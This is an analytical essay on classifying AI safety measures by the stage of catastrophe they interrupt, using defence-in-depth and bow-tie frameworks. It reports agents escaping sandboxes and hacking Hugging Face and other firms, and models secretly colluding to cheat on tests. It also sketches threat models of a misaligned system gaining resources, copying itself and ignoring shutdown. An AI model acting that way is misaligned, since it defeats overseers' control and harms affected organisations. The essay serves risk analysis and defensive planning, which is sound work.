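# Sorting AI Safety Measures by the Stage of a Catastrophe They Interrupt

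## Three points at which a catastrophe can be stopped

A catastrophe has to start, then grow, then pass the point from which nobody can recover, and people can interrupt it at each of these stages. Researchers who study extreme risks use the stages to sort safety measures, which are any technical, organisational, legal or physical steps people take to lower the chance or the size of a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg developed the scheme in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) for threats to the whole species, including asteroids, nuclear war and engineered viruses as well as artificial intelligence (AI).

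A developer might test an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools, in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to have no way out. The agent could then find a flaw, reach the internet and break into other companies' machines. Something close to this has already happened. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms, and that the EU could open formal probes as early as December.

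The agent in the example hacked four companies, which is not a catastrophe but could lead to one if the agent keeps going. Its developer had the first chance to stop it, by training it differently or building a better sandbox. If the agent then copies itself onto rented servers, the cloud companies that own them can still find the copies, cancel the accounts and cut the connections while the copies are few. If the companies are too slow, and the agent ends up running on several continents and knocks out power and payment systems, recovery depends on whether people can feed and govern themselves without those systems for long enough to take them back.

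### Layers in a nuclear plant

Defence in depth means relying on several layers, so that safety survives the failure of some. The idea began in military strategy, as the online discussion board EA Forum notes in its entry on the term, and nuclear engineers have since worked it out in great detail. INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), also known by its number, INSAG-10, sets out five levels. (INSAG is the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA.)

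Level 1 is cautious design and good construction, so that little goes wrong. At Level 2, control and surveillance systems catch a deviation and bring the plant back to normal. Level 3 consists of safety systems for accidents the designers planned for. If a pipe carrying cooling water breaks, for example, these systems start up and keep the core cool. If they all fail, the plant is in a state outside its design, and the operators turn to Level 4, accident management, which may mean pumping in fresh water from any source they can find. Level 5 applies outside the plant. If a large amount of radioactive material escapes, the authorities tell people to shelter or leave, and they control what people eat.

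INSAG puts prevention first because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state. Measures that keep it in that state are therefore more effective and more predictable than measures that limit the damage afterwards. But in INSAG's view, having several defences does not justify running a plant with one of them missing, and accident management may not excuse a bad design. An operator needs evacuation plans even if it expects the first four levels to hold.

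Level 4 is valuable because trained staff usually have time to intervene. Investigators of severe accidents found that in most cases a substantial period passes between the first fault and the moment when core damage becomes unavoidable. But Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some AI incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

The arrangement also depends on the levels failing separately. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so engineers place duplicate safety systems physically apart. Independence also makes reliability easier to measure. When several independent levels stand between a fault and a disaster, each can have a moderate failure rate, such as one in a hundred trials, which engineers can observe in past experience. INSAG points out that when the levels are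 few or depend on each other, each has to be so reliable that experience yields little data about it. For example, nobody runs enough trials to confirm a failure rate of one in ten million.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels as the basis for judging whether a plant's defences are complete.

### Slices with holes

The psychologist James Reason illustrated the same idea in *Human error* (2000), comparing real defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

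Reason traces the holes to two causes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, like the operators at Chernobyl who broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers introduced earlier, perhaps by many years, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a shift with too few people. Latent conditions matter more for mapping defences, because people can find and repair them before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

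One weakness of this picture is that it makes the slices look independent. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The label on the X-ray, the mark on the patient's skin and the check in the operating room are three slices, but an emergency can rush or cancel all three at once. This is called correlated failure, which means that measures fail in the same cases more often than they would by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* also notes that the metaphor draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That works well enough for a hospital, but a terrorist looks for the holes, and an AI system trying to get out might do the same. Accident statistics then underestimate how often the holes will line up.

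### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply defence in depth to humanity as a whole. They divide a catastrophe into three stages and match each with a layer of defence.

| Stage | What happens | Layer of defence | Chance of getting past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The catastrophe starts | Prevention | c |
| Scaling | It grows to global size | Response | g |
| Endgame | It becomes irreversible | Resilience | e |

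Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes, and it has to happen in advance. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe, once begun, becomes global. Much of the preparation for response also happens in advance, so the timing of the work does not determine which layer it belongs to. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. People live all over the planet, some out of contact for months or with several years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild. The nuclear scheme has no real counterpart to resilience, because its fifth level protects the population around one plant, with a working country to help them.

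The paper that proposes the three-stage scheme acknowledges that the boundaries are not crisp and that one activity may help at several stages. The word "resilience" adds to the confusion, because writers on AI often use it more broadly than the scheme does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it as society's capacity to absorb and recover from shocks, and sets no minimum size for those shocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that also follows defence in depth, places monitoring and response under "societal resilience". A hospital that keeps paper records in case of a cyberattack would be resilient in either sense, but the three-stage scheme would count the records as response, since they limit the damage long before it is global.

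### Multiplying the three chances

To cause extinction, a threat has to get past all three layers. For a given threat and a given period, say until 2100, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore write the probability of extinction as

p = c · g · e

where c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that it then gets past response, given that it has passed prevention, and e is the probability that it gets past resilience, given that it has passed both.

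To use invented numbers, if c is 0.2, g is 0.1 and e is 0.05, then a catastrophe starts in 200 of 1,000 possible futures. It becomes global in 20 of those 200 and ends in extinction in one of those 20, so p is 0.001.

Both g and e are conditional probabilities and are easy to misread. In the example, prevention fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and g is the share of those 200 in which response fails too. The overall chance of a global catastrophe is c · g, or 20 in 1,000. Those 200 futures are not a representative sample, because an AI system that got past its developer's tests may have done so by being good at deceiving people, in which case it will probably deceive the response team too. Suppose the team stops nine in ten of the incidents it practises on, but only half of those that such a system causes. Then g is 0.5 rather than 0.1, and p rises fivefold to 0.005. An estimate of e likewise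 has to assume a world where the networks may be down and some governments may have stopped working.

The formula multiplies conditional probabilities, so it holds however strongly the layers' failures are correlated, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Estimating g from a routine drill introduces errors because the drill doesn't reproduce those earlier failures.

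A value near 1 means that little can be done at that stage. The paper's example is a large asteroid. Any catastrophe it causes is almost certain to be global, so g is close to 1, and effort should go into deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. Halving any one of the three numbers halves p, which matters when dividing a budget between the layers.

### What the terms mean for AI

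An AI catastrophe can begin with a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that fit its training but was not the one the researchers intended. A catastrophe can also begin with misuse, when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance to design a virus. The two can overlap, since somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

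Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report wide disagreement among experts, some of whom find such scenarios implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Gruetzemacher bases a classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The difference also matters for the three stages, because response can still succeed while regaining control is possible, but after that the loss is permanent. Response begins with containment, which means stopping a system already out of control from operating or spreading further, and then removes the threat.

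The 2020 framework from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues covers only extinction, and they state that other ways of ruining humanity's future are outside its scope. It needs extending for AI, which could cause a permanent loss without extinction. Bengio and colleagues mention the marginalisation of humanity alongside its extinction, and Gruetzemacher observes that people could survive but permanently lose control, in a future they would be unable to change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) singles out gradual permanent disempowerment as needing extra attention to who holds the right to decide and whether people can in practice take back what they have delegated.

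Irreversible harm covers extinction, permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence over the future. With this wider meaning, e is the chance of any of these outcomes given a global catastrophe, so it can only stay the same or go up. The value of particular measures also changes. For example, a shelter with several years of food may save the species from extinction, but it doesn't stop an AI system from running the world outside.

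### What such a map is for

Sorting safety measures this way shows what exists at each stage, what is missing, and which measures could fail together. The gaps are sometimes obvious. Gruetzemacher finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with prevention and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), and that very little covers what to do once control is lost.

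A full column can mislead, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a cascade and keeping the capacity to recover each require their own evidence. A test showing that a model refuses dangerous requests is evidence about prevention, but not about whether anyone could shut down a stolen copy. Measures at different stages may also depend on the same thing. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the contingency plan for a power outage on a computer, because the outage would make the plan inaccessible.

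## Drawing the path from first failure to irreversible harm

Before sorting safety measures, we have to write down the chain of events they should interrupt, from a first failure to irreversible harm. "AI escapes and humanity loses control" is too vague because it doesn't show where a shutdown order would help and where it would come too late. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a usable scenario contains: the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order, the places where existing barriers could succeed or fail, and the final harm.

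### Working back from the outcome

Drawing the path starts with choosing an irreversible outcome, because different outcomes need different things to go wrong. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains, extinction requires something that reaches every survivor, however remote, whereas a permanent collapse or loss of influence can leave people alive. Showing that AI could cause a global disaster is therefore not enough to show that it could cause any of these outcomes. Permanence is especially hard to establish. A society that has not recovered after fifty years might recover later, so whoever draws the path has to explain what would prevent that.

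The map-maker starts with the chosen outcome, asks what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question for each earlier event until reaching the onset, the event that counts as the start of the catastrophe. Engineers draw this reasoning as a fault tree, which Touzet and colleagues describe as having the unwanted event at the top and its causes below, linked by AND where all of them are needed and by OR where any one is enough. For example, an AI agent gets out of its sandbox if it finds a flaw AND has the skill to use it, OR if an employee lets it out. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also recommends working backward from the hazard to its causes.

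Working backwards from the irreversible harm limits the path to events that lead to it. Starting from a failure and asking what might come next produces an event tree, which branches at every safeguard according to whether it works, and most of the branches end in minor harm at most. An event tree is still a good check on a finished path, since it shows where a working safeguard would have stopped the sequence.

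Next, the map-maker marks each transition between two events and writes beside it the conditions it requires. Each transition needs its own evidence, as each layer of defence does. Safety measures act on these conditions. If a transition requires money, for example, checks on payments might block it. But blocking one transition closes only that path, so the map-maker should look for ways round it before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

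A formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows what this kind of path leaves out:

P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three irreversible outcomes, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once C has happened. In terms of the three stages, P(C) is c · g and 1 − Q is e, so c · g · e covers only the first term. The second term covers irreversible outcomes without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence. Anyone who draws the path without it is assuming that its probability is zero.

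### Labels from the 2020 scheme

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask why the defence at each stage would fail, and give every risk one label per stage. The label for a risk's origin depends on how many people it takes to start the catastrophe and what they know about the harm.

| | They do not foresee the harm | They foresee it but do not intend it | They intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen: a new technology behaves in a way its makers did not expect | Accident: an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory | Malicious: terrorists release a virus |
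| Many people | Latent: an industry uses a material for decades before anyone learns that it is dangerous | Commons: countries fail to act together on global warming | Conflict: a war escalates |

Natural risks, such as asteroids, start without human action. The line between few and many people is somewhere around 100,000 to a million, but most plausible risks fall well to one side of it.

A risk's scaling label depends on how much damage has occurred by the time people could first react. A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, is already global by then. A leverage risk grows in a few huge steps, as when a handful of people at the top of a chain of command start a nuclear war. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many moderate steps. Leverage risks offer few chances to intervene, although blocking a single step can prevent most of the damage. Cascading risks offer more chances,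 and acting on the early ones prevents the most damage.

In the endgame, a catastrophe can kill everyone directly in three ways. It can be everywhere people could live (ubiquity), people can carry it (vector), or someone can deliberately try to reach everybody (agency). It can also cause extinction indirectly, by making the environment unfit for human life (habitat) or taking away an ability that society needs to survive in the long term (capability).

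The scheme's main advantage is that it groups risks by what would stop them. For example, restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many malicious risks, whatever the attackers' aims. The scheme also separates scenarios that look alike. A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm and ends in a nuclear winter is labelled accident, leverage and habitat. If the war grows out of a conventional one and civilisation never recovers, the labels are conflict, leverage and capability, and early-warning systems matter less than diplomacy. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggest that AI companies narrow the scheme to AI and use it to look for risks they have missed. But the labels don't replace the path, because two quite different chains of events can have the same three labels.

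### Five steps from development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path into five steps that fit AI more closely. Somebody develops a capability, users gain access to it (diffusion), somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes initial harm, and further damage follows (impact). In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails tailored to an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm is the theft of sensitive information. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the information to a foreign state and people die as a result.

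People can intervene before each step. A developer can leave a capability out of its model, or offer the model to fewer users. The three later kinds of intervention have names of their own:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff contact details out of the criminal's reach.
- Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm. The company might train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails.
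- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company might have put some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

Bernardi and colleagues stress these later interventions because it gets harder to control how AI is developed and spread as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

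To draw a path, they advise choosing one use, harm or impact of interest and filling in the other steps to match it. They add that the same events could fit the five steps in several equally valid ways.

The chain has three steps before any harm occurs, which makes it more detailed there than the 2020 scheme. It is less detailed after the initial harm, because its last step, "impact", covers everything from one stolen blueprint to human extinction. Anyone who wants to distinguish response from resilience has to divide that step further.

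### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and its consequences. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for assessing the risk of autonomous systems while they run, requires exactly one central event, with every barrier on one side of it or the other, and allows lines to branch or join only at that event. The central event does not have to be the harm itself. In one of the framework's diagrams, the central event counts as minor because the vehicle's emergency brake can still override the main controller before anything worse happens.

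Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for AI whose central event is that people lose effective control over a powerful agent. The causes on the left include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The preventive barriers are limits on computing power, red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. On the right, the agent pursues its own goals, acquires resources and causes a global catastrophe. The barriers there are internationally coordinated shutdown, incident response planned in advance, and human oversight of the agent's actions. Human oversight looks out of place on that side, since people who have lost effective control of an agent are unlikely to be able to supervise it.

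Bow-ties are quick to draw. In the study behind *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents each drew one for a risk they had tried to reduce, and the interviewer asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of each preventive control. Koessler and Schuett value the method for its focus on controls, but they warn that it assumes a simple chain of causes and ignores interactions between the controls. In their own example, the central event is a model copying itself, and physical access controls appear on both sides, first to prevent the copying and later to contain the copies. These look like two barriers, but a single stolen key card might get past both. For more complex risks, Koessler and Schuett suggest going on to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which models a system as controllers, the processes they control and the feedback between them.

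The three schemes work well together. The five-step chain details what happens before the onset, the bow-tie requires the map-maker to name the onset and put barriers on either side of it, and the 2020 labels show which other risks the same measures might reduce. A three-stage map needs a second dividing line on the right side of the bow-tie, at the point where the damage becomes global.

### A misaligned system that gains resources

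Suppose the irreversible outcome is permanent loss of human influence, and the onset is the moment when a misaligned system begins to operate outside its developer's control. Working back from the outcome and then writing the transitions in the order they happen gives this path:

| Transition | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Training produces a system with an unintended aim | Training rewards behaviour that resembles the intended aim, and tests miss the difference |
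| The system gets out of its developer's control (onset) | It has tools or network access, can get past the barriers, and its aim favours doing so |
| It gains money, computing power and copies of itself | These help its aim, and the people who supply them do not notice or do not act |
| It becomes a global catastrophe | Shutdown fails because copies survive, governments do not coordinate, or societies depend too much on systems it controls |
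| People permanently lose their influence | It can resist every later attempt to take control back |

Much of the dispute about this path concerns the third transition. The usual argument for it, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system would seek them whatever its goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as conditional. Resources may help a system with its task, but whether it pursues them depends on the system and on the limits people place on it. Not every capable system has to seek power or resist being stopped.

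Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that people who argue that AI could take over suddenly rarely describe a physical path. They treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Chin's flowchart borrows a fictional story in which such a system makes biological weapons and builds drones, and most of the measures in it come before the system exists. Placing them that early would be right if a superintelligence could defeat every later barrier. In the path above, however, a much weaker system might reach the third transition, and responders could still act.

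The fourth transition depends partly on whether a shutdown order works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a loss scenario in which a system has a kill switch, but its controller misunderstands its goals. The system obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. The condition to write down is therefore that the system ignores the order and nobody can enforce it from outside, for instance by cutting the power.

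Evidence from real incidents bears mainly on the second transition. Anthropic recounts in its own incident review that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw before entering Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So models can get out, at least with weakened safeguards. The incident doesn't show whether they could support themselves afterwards or survive a coordinated attempt to remove them.

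### Is the AI risk still "unseen"?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified a similar path in 2020. In their example, an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives. They labelled its origin as "unseen", its scaling as "leverage" and its endgame as "agency".

They chose "unseen" because nobody at the time knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave like this. Chin notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. AI companies' safety frameworks also commonly include tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer who lost control of a system today would have known of the danger but not intended it, so the origin would be an accident.

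Different measures apply under the new label. For unseen risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend general norms of risk management and regular searches for unidentified dangers. For accidents, they add failsafe designs, operating routines for known scenarios, insurance that makes developers bear the expected cost, and in some cases switching to a safer technology.

Foresight comes in degrees, though, and the 2020 paper still counts a risk as largely unseen if the people running the activity are mostly unaware of it, even when others have warned them. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering cybersecurity test questions set up a secret message board and swapped ideas for cheating. Staff did not notice for weeks. The general hazard was familiar, but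 this form of it surprised OpenAI. "Accident" is the better label for the risk as a whole, and searching for unknown failures remains worthwhile. If developers see the danger and carry on because their rivals would, they also face the coordination problem of a commons risk.

"Leverage" depends on how the system grows. The 2020 paper assumes a single algorithmic leap but allows that the risk might instead cascade rapidly. The path in the table looks more like a cascade, in which the system adds one account, server or copy after another, unless it captures something that controls many machines at once, such as a large cloud provider. The Hugging Face intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. The damage stayed limited, but a larger incident of this kind would give defenders many chances to interrupt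 it and very little time for each.

"Agency" still fits, because a system pursuing its own aims could anticipate plans for survival or recovery and work against them. But the 2020 labels cover only extinction. If people survive without influence, the closest label for the result is "capability", since society can no longer change its own course.

### A pandemic begun with AI help

For misuse, suppose the outcome is extinction and the onset is the first infections after someone releases a pathogen on purpose.

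| Transition | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| A group that wants to cause mass harm gains access to a capable model | The model lacks safeguards, or the group gets round them |
| The group makes a pathogen with the model's help | The help fills a real gap, and the group has the other skills and materials it needs |
| The group releases it and people fall ill (onset) | Nobody stops the group first, and the pathogen works |
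| The outbreak becomes a global catastrophe | The disease spreads between people faster than others can detect and contain it |
| Humanity dies out | The disease reaches and kills even isolated people, or the survivors cannot sustain themselves |

The second transition is the most disputed. Chin describes AI's role as uplift, meaning it makes steps on a known route to a weapon easier or opens them to more people. Studies of language models alone disagreed about whether the uplift was significant. The risk was clearer when people combined the models with specialised biological design tools. In the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, the perpetrator already had advanced equipment and the skill to use it. AI would matter most for someone without that knowledge. The attacks also show why the fourth transition needs its own condition. Anthrax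 does not normally pass from person to person, so the anthrax letters could not start an epidemic.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic released by terrorists as malicious, cascading and vector. Help from AI doesn't change any of the three. The origin is malicious because the group intended harm, even if it never meant to cause extinction. If researchers used the same AI model for legitimate work and the pathogen escaped, the origin would be an accident, though everything after the first infections could be the same. Laboratory safety would then matter a great deal, while background checks on customers would do little.

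Extinction by "vector" is hard to bring about because the disease would have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated communities. If it killed 99.9999 per cent of humanity, about 8,000 people out of eight billion would remain. If they then died out because they couldn't recover, the extinction would technically be indirect. But a disease that kills so many must be able to reach nearly everyone, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise analysing it as a direct risk too.

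AI contributes to this path only before the release. The disease then spreads as any other would, so the measures that apply are largely those for any severe pandemic. In the path of the misaligned system, by contrast, the AI is still acting at the last transition.

### Moving the onset

Which measures count as prevention depends on where a diagram places the onset, and published diagrams place it differently. In Chin's path for a biological attack, the central event is the release of the weapon. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has a similar bow-tie, but its central event is an AI model providing information on how to make the weapon. It therefore classes checks on customers' identities and filters on the model's output as reactive controls, though both would be preventive if the onset were the release. Neither diagram is wrong, but a reader who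 counted the reactive measures in each would get different answers about how well society had prepared its response.

The probabilities also change from stage to stage. In an invented example, a misaligned system gets loose in 200 of 1,000 possible futures, gains substantial resources in 50 of those 200, and causes a global catastrophe in 20 of those 50.

| Onset | c | g | c · g |
|---|---|---|---|
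| The system gets loose | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The system has gained substantial resources | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

With the later onset, prevention looks four times better and response four times worse, although nothing in the world has changed. The overall chance of a global catastrophe is still 0.02, and e is also unchanged. Comparing c or g between two maps therefore makes sense only if both use the same onset.

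Legislation can set onsets too. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would also have to report events including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction and loss of control, but only if they happened outside structured testing. OpenAI (2026) describes the Hugging Face intrusion as an incident "during model evaluation", so the bill might not have required a report of the case its sponsors cited. Excluding tests from the onset makes sense only if a test's effects do not spread beyond it.

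A good onset is an event that people could observe, early enough that they can still respond. The misaligned system leaving its developer's control meets both conditions, as do the first infections in the pandemic. Once the system has left, other organisations also have to help. People may still notice an observable event late. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, but the company discovered them only in its July review, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

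The path should therefore show the expected moment of detection separately from the onset. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge scaling from the time when people could first react, so a delay in detection can change how a risk is classified. A system that spread slowly from server to server would normally be a cascading risk, but it would be a large risk if nobody could detect it until it was everywhere. Response measures could then do as little as they can after an asteroid strike.

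## Deciding which stage a measure belongs to

Once the path and its onset are written down, each safety measure is sorted by which of c, g and e it changes most, with the earlier stages held fixed. A prevention measure makes the onset less likely. A response measure makes a global catastrophe less likely, given that the onset has happened. A resilience measure makes irreversible harm less likely, given that the catastrophe is already global.

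Bernardi and colleagues define defence and remedy in much the same way, each time holding the previous step of their chain fixed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that an activity often helps mainly at one stage, so a measure should often belong naturally to one stage.

Two of the developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* built different controls into their agents. One agent asks its user for confirmation before it runs a function that deletes a policy. The other takes only actions that people can undo. Confirmation makes a wrong deletion less likely, so it is prevention. Reversibility doesn't reduce the number of mistakes but limits the harm from each one, which makes it response on a very small scale.

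"Most" means by the largest factor, because the three chances multiply. Take the invented numbers from the previous section, in which an agent gets loose in 200 of 1,000 possible futures and causes a global catastrophe in 20 of those, so that c is 0.2 and g is 0.1. Suppose the developer installs a monitor that stops 40 of the 200 agents before they get out, which lowers c to 0.16. Of the 160 agents that still get out, 16 would have caused a global catastrophe, but the monitor's alarms help staff stop eight of those, which lowers g to 0.05. The monitor stops five times as many agents before they get out as after, but it cuts c by only a fifth and g by half. Its main stage is therefore response, and prevention comes second.

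Holding the earlier stages fixed avoids an error in the arithmetic. Suppose that amateurs start 100 outbreaks and skilled attackers another 100, again in 1,000 futures. Health services fail to contain five of the amateurs' outbreaks and 15 of the skilled attackers', so g is 0.1. Suppliers of synthetic DNA then begin to screen their orders, which stops every amateur. Only the skilled attackers' 100 outbreaks remain, 15 of them become global, and g rises to 0.15. The health services are as good as before, but they face harder cases on average, so the rise in g doesn't mean that screening weakened the response. Finding a measure's effect on g therefore requires comparing the same outbreaks with and without it.

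### Why the date of the work is the wrong test

A measure taken before a catastrophe can still be response rather than prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count as response any step that may keep a catastrophe from becoming global, including work that disaster planners would call mitigation and do years ahead. They deliberately depart from the usage of the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, which applies "response" roughly to emergency services and public assistance during a disaster and immediately after it.

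A measure belongs to the stage at which it takes effect, even if it was prepared much earlier. A vaccine stockpile built ten years before an outbreak does nothing to make the first infections less likely. It helps only once people are falling ill, so it belongs to response. Stored food belongs to resilience for the same reason. If measures were sorted by when they were prepared, nearly every useful one would count as prevention, since people can build very little from scratch during a disaster, and response and resilience would look empty even in a well-prepared country.

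A measure carried out after the harm can also belong to an earlier stage. Courts punish criminals after the harm, but Bernardi and colleagues place punishment before the harmful use because its crucial effect is to discourage people beforehand.

Published lists give more weight to when a measure is applied than the rule would. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) separates "development", the methods developers apply before they deploy a system, from "control", the tools for use afterwards. But a catastrophe rarely begins at deployment. Millions of people may use a model for years before anyone comes close to causing one, and a control that blocks a dangerous request during that time counts as prevention.

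The word "resilience" causes a similar problem. The Singapore Consensus puts DNA synthesis screening under societal resilience, and so does the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes it as a way to "resist" a shock. But screening is prevention, because it keeps an attacker from getting the material for a pathogen. Copying the headings from either list into a three-stage map would put some measures in the resilience column that do nothing once a disaster is global.

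### Twenty-two measures and their places

The table applies the rule to the two paths from the previous section. The onsets are again the misaligned system leaving its developer's control and the first infections of the pandemic. The measures come mostly from the two reports just mentioned, from Gruetzemacher, and from *AI Safety Interventions*, an online index of work on alignment, control and governance. The table shows the stage at which each measure would act if it worked, but not how well it works.

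| Measure | Path | Main stage | Second stage | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Misaligned system | Prevention | Response | A system with the intended aims has no reason to get out, and one that gets out by accident may still obey a shutdown order |
| Removal of hazardous training data | Pandemic | Prevention | None | The model lacks knowledge that the group needs |
| Pre-release testing | Both | Prevention | None | The developer can hold back or repair a model that shows a dangerous ability |
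| Refusals | Pandemic | Prevention | None | The group has to get round them or do without the model's help |
| Access checks on customers | Pandemic | Prevention | Response | Suspicious customers get no account, and the records may help police to stop a second release |
| DNA synthesis screening | Pandemic | Prevention | None | Suppliers refuse to make dangerous sequences |
| Penalties for harmful use | Pandemic | Prevention | None | The threat puts some people off |
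| Sandboxing | Misaligned system | Prevention | None | The system has fewer ways out |
| Limits on computing power for training | Misaligned system | Prevention | None | Fewer developers can build a system able to get out |
| Security of model weights against theft | Pandemic | Prevention | None | The group cannot strip the safeguards from a copy it does not have |
| Incident reporting | Misaligned system | Prevention | Response | Other developers can fix the same flaw, and a fast report also helps people to stop a system that is still loose |
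| Monitoring of agents | Misaligned system | Prevention or response | The other of the two | It depends on whether the alarm comes before or after the agent gets out |
| Security of model weights against self-copying | Misaligned system | Response | Prevention | A system that already acts outside its developer's control cannot set up copies elsewhere |
| Shutdown arrangements | Misaligned system | Response | Prevention | People can stop a loose system while its copies are few, and the prospect may deter it |
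| Emergency cut-off of computing power | Misaligned system | Response | Prevention | Copies cannot run without computers, and the prospect may deter the system |
| Software patching | Misaligned system | Response | Prevention | A loose system finds fewer machines to break into, and a patched sandbox has fewer ways out |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Pandemic | Response | None | Health services can isolate the first patients and trace their contacts |
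| Vaccine and protective-equipment stocks | Pandemic | Response | Resilience | Fewer people pass the disease on, and essential workers can carry on if it spreads worldwide |
| Food reserves | Both | Resilience | Response | People can eat while farming and transport are down, and leaders can order a shutdown with less fear of famine |
| Manual operation of infrastructure | Misaligned system | Resilience | Response | People can live without the systems the AI holds until they take them back, and local failures spread less |
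| Human-held keys for robots and other autonomous machines | Misaligned system | Resilience | Response | A system that cannot command machines by itself is less able to resist later attempts to take control back |
| Isolated shelters | Pandemic | Resilience | None | The disease does not reach the people inside |

Some entries on published lists need to be split to fit this table. "Compute controls", for example, can mean a limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model, or an order to switch off a data centre where a loose system is running. The limit lowers c and the order lowers g, so they need separate rows. By the same rule, nearly everything in *AI Safety Interventions* is prevention, apart from a few entries such as kill switches for computer clusters.

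The stage a measure belongs to depends on the path to catastrophe as well as on the measure. If criminals use AI to attack a power grid and the onset is their first successful break-in, patching the grid's software would be mainly prevention. The table lists patching as mainly response because, on the path it covers, the misaligned system has already escaped when it starts looking for other people's machines.

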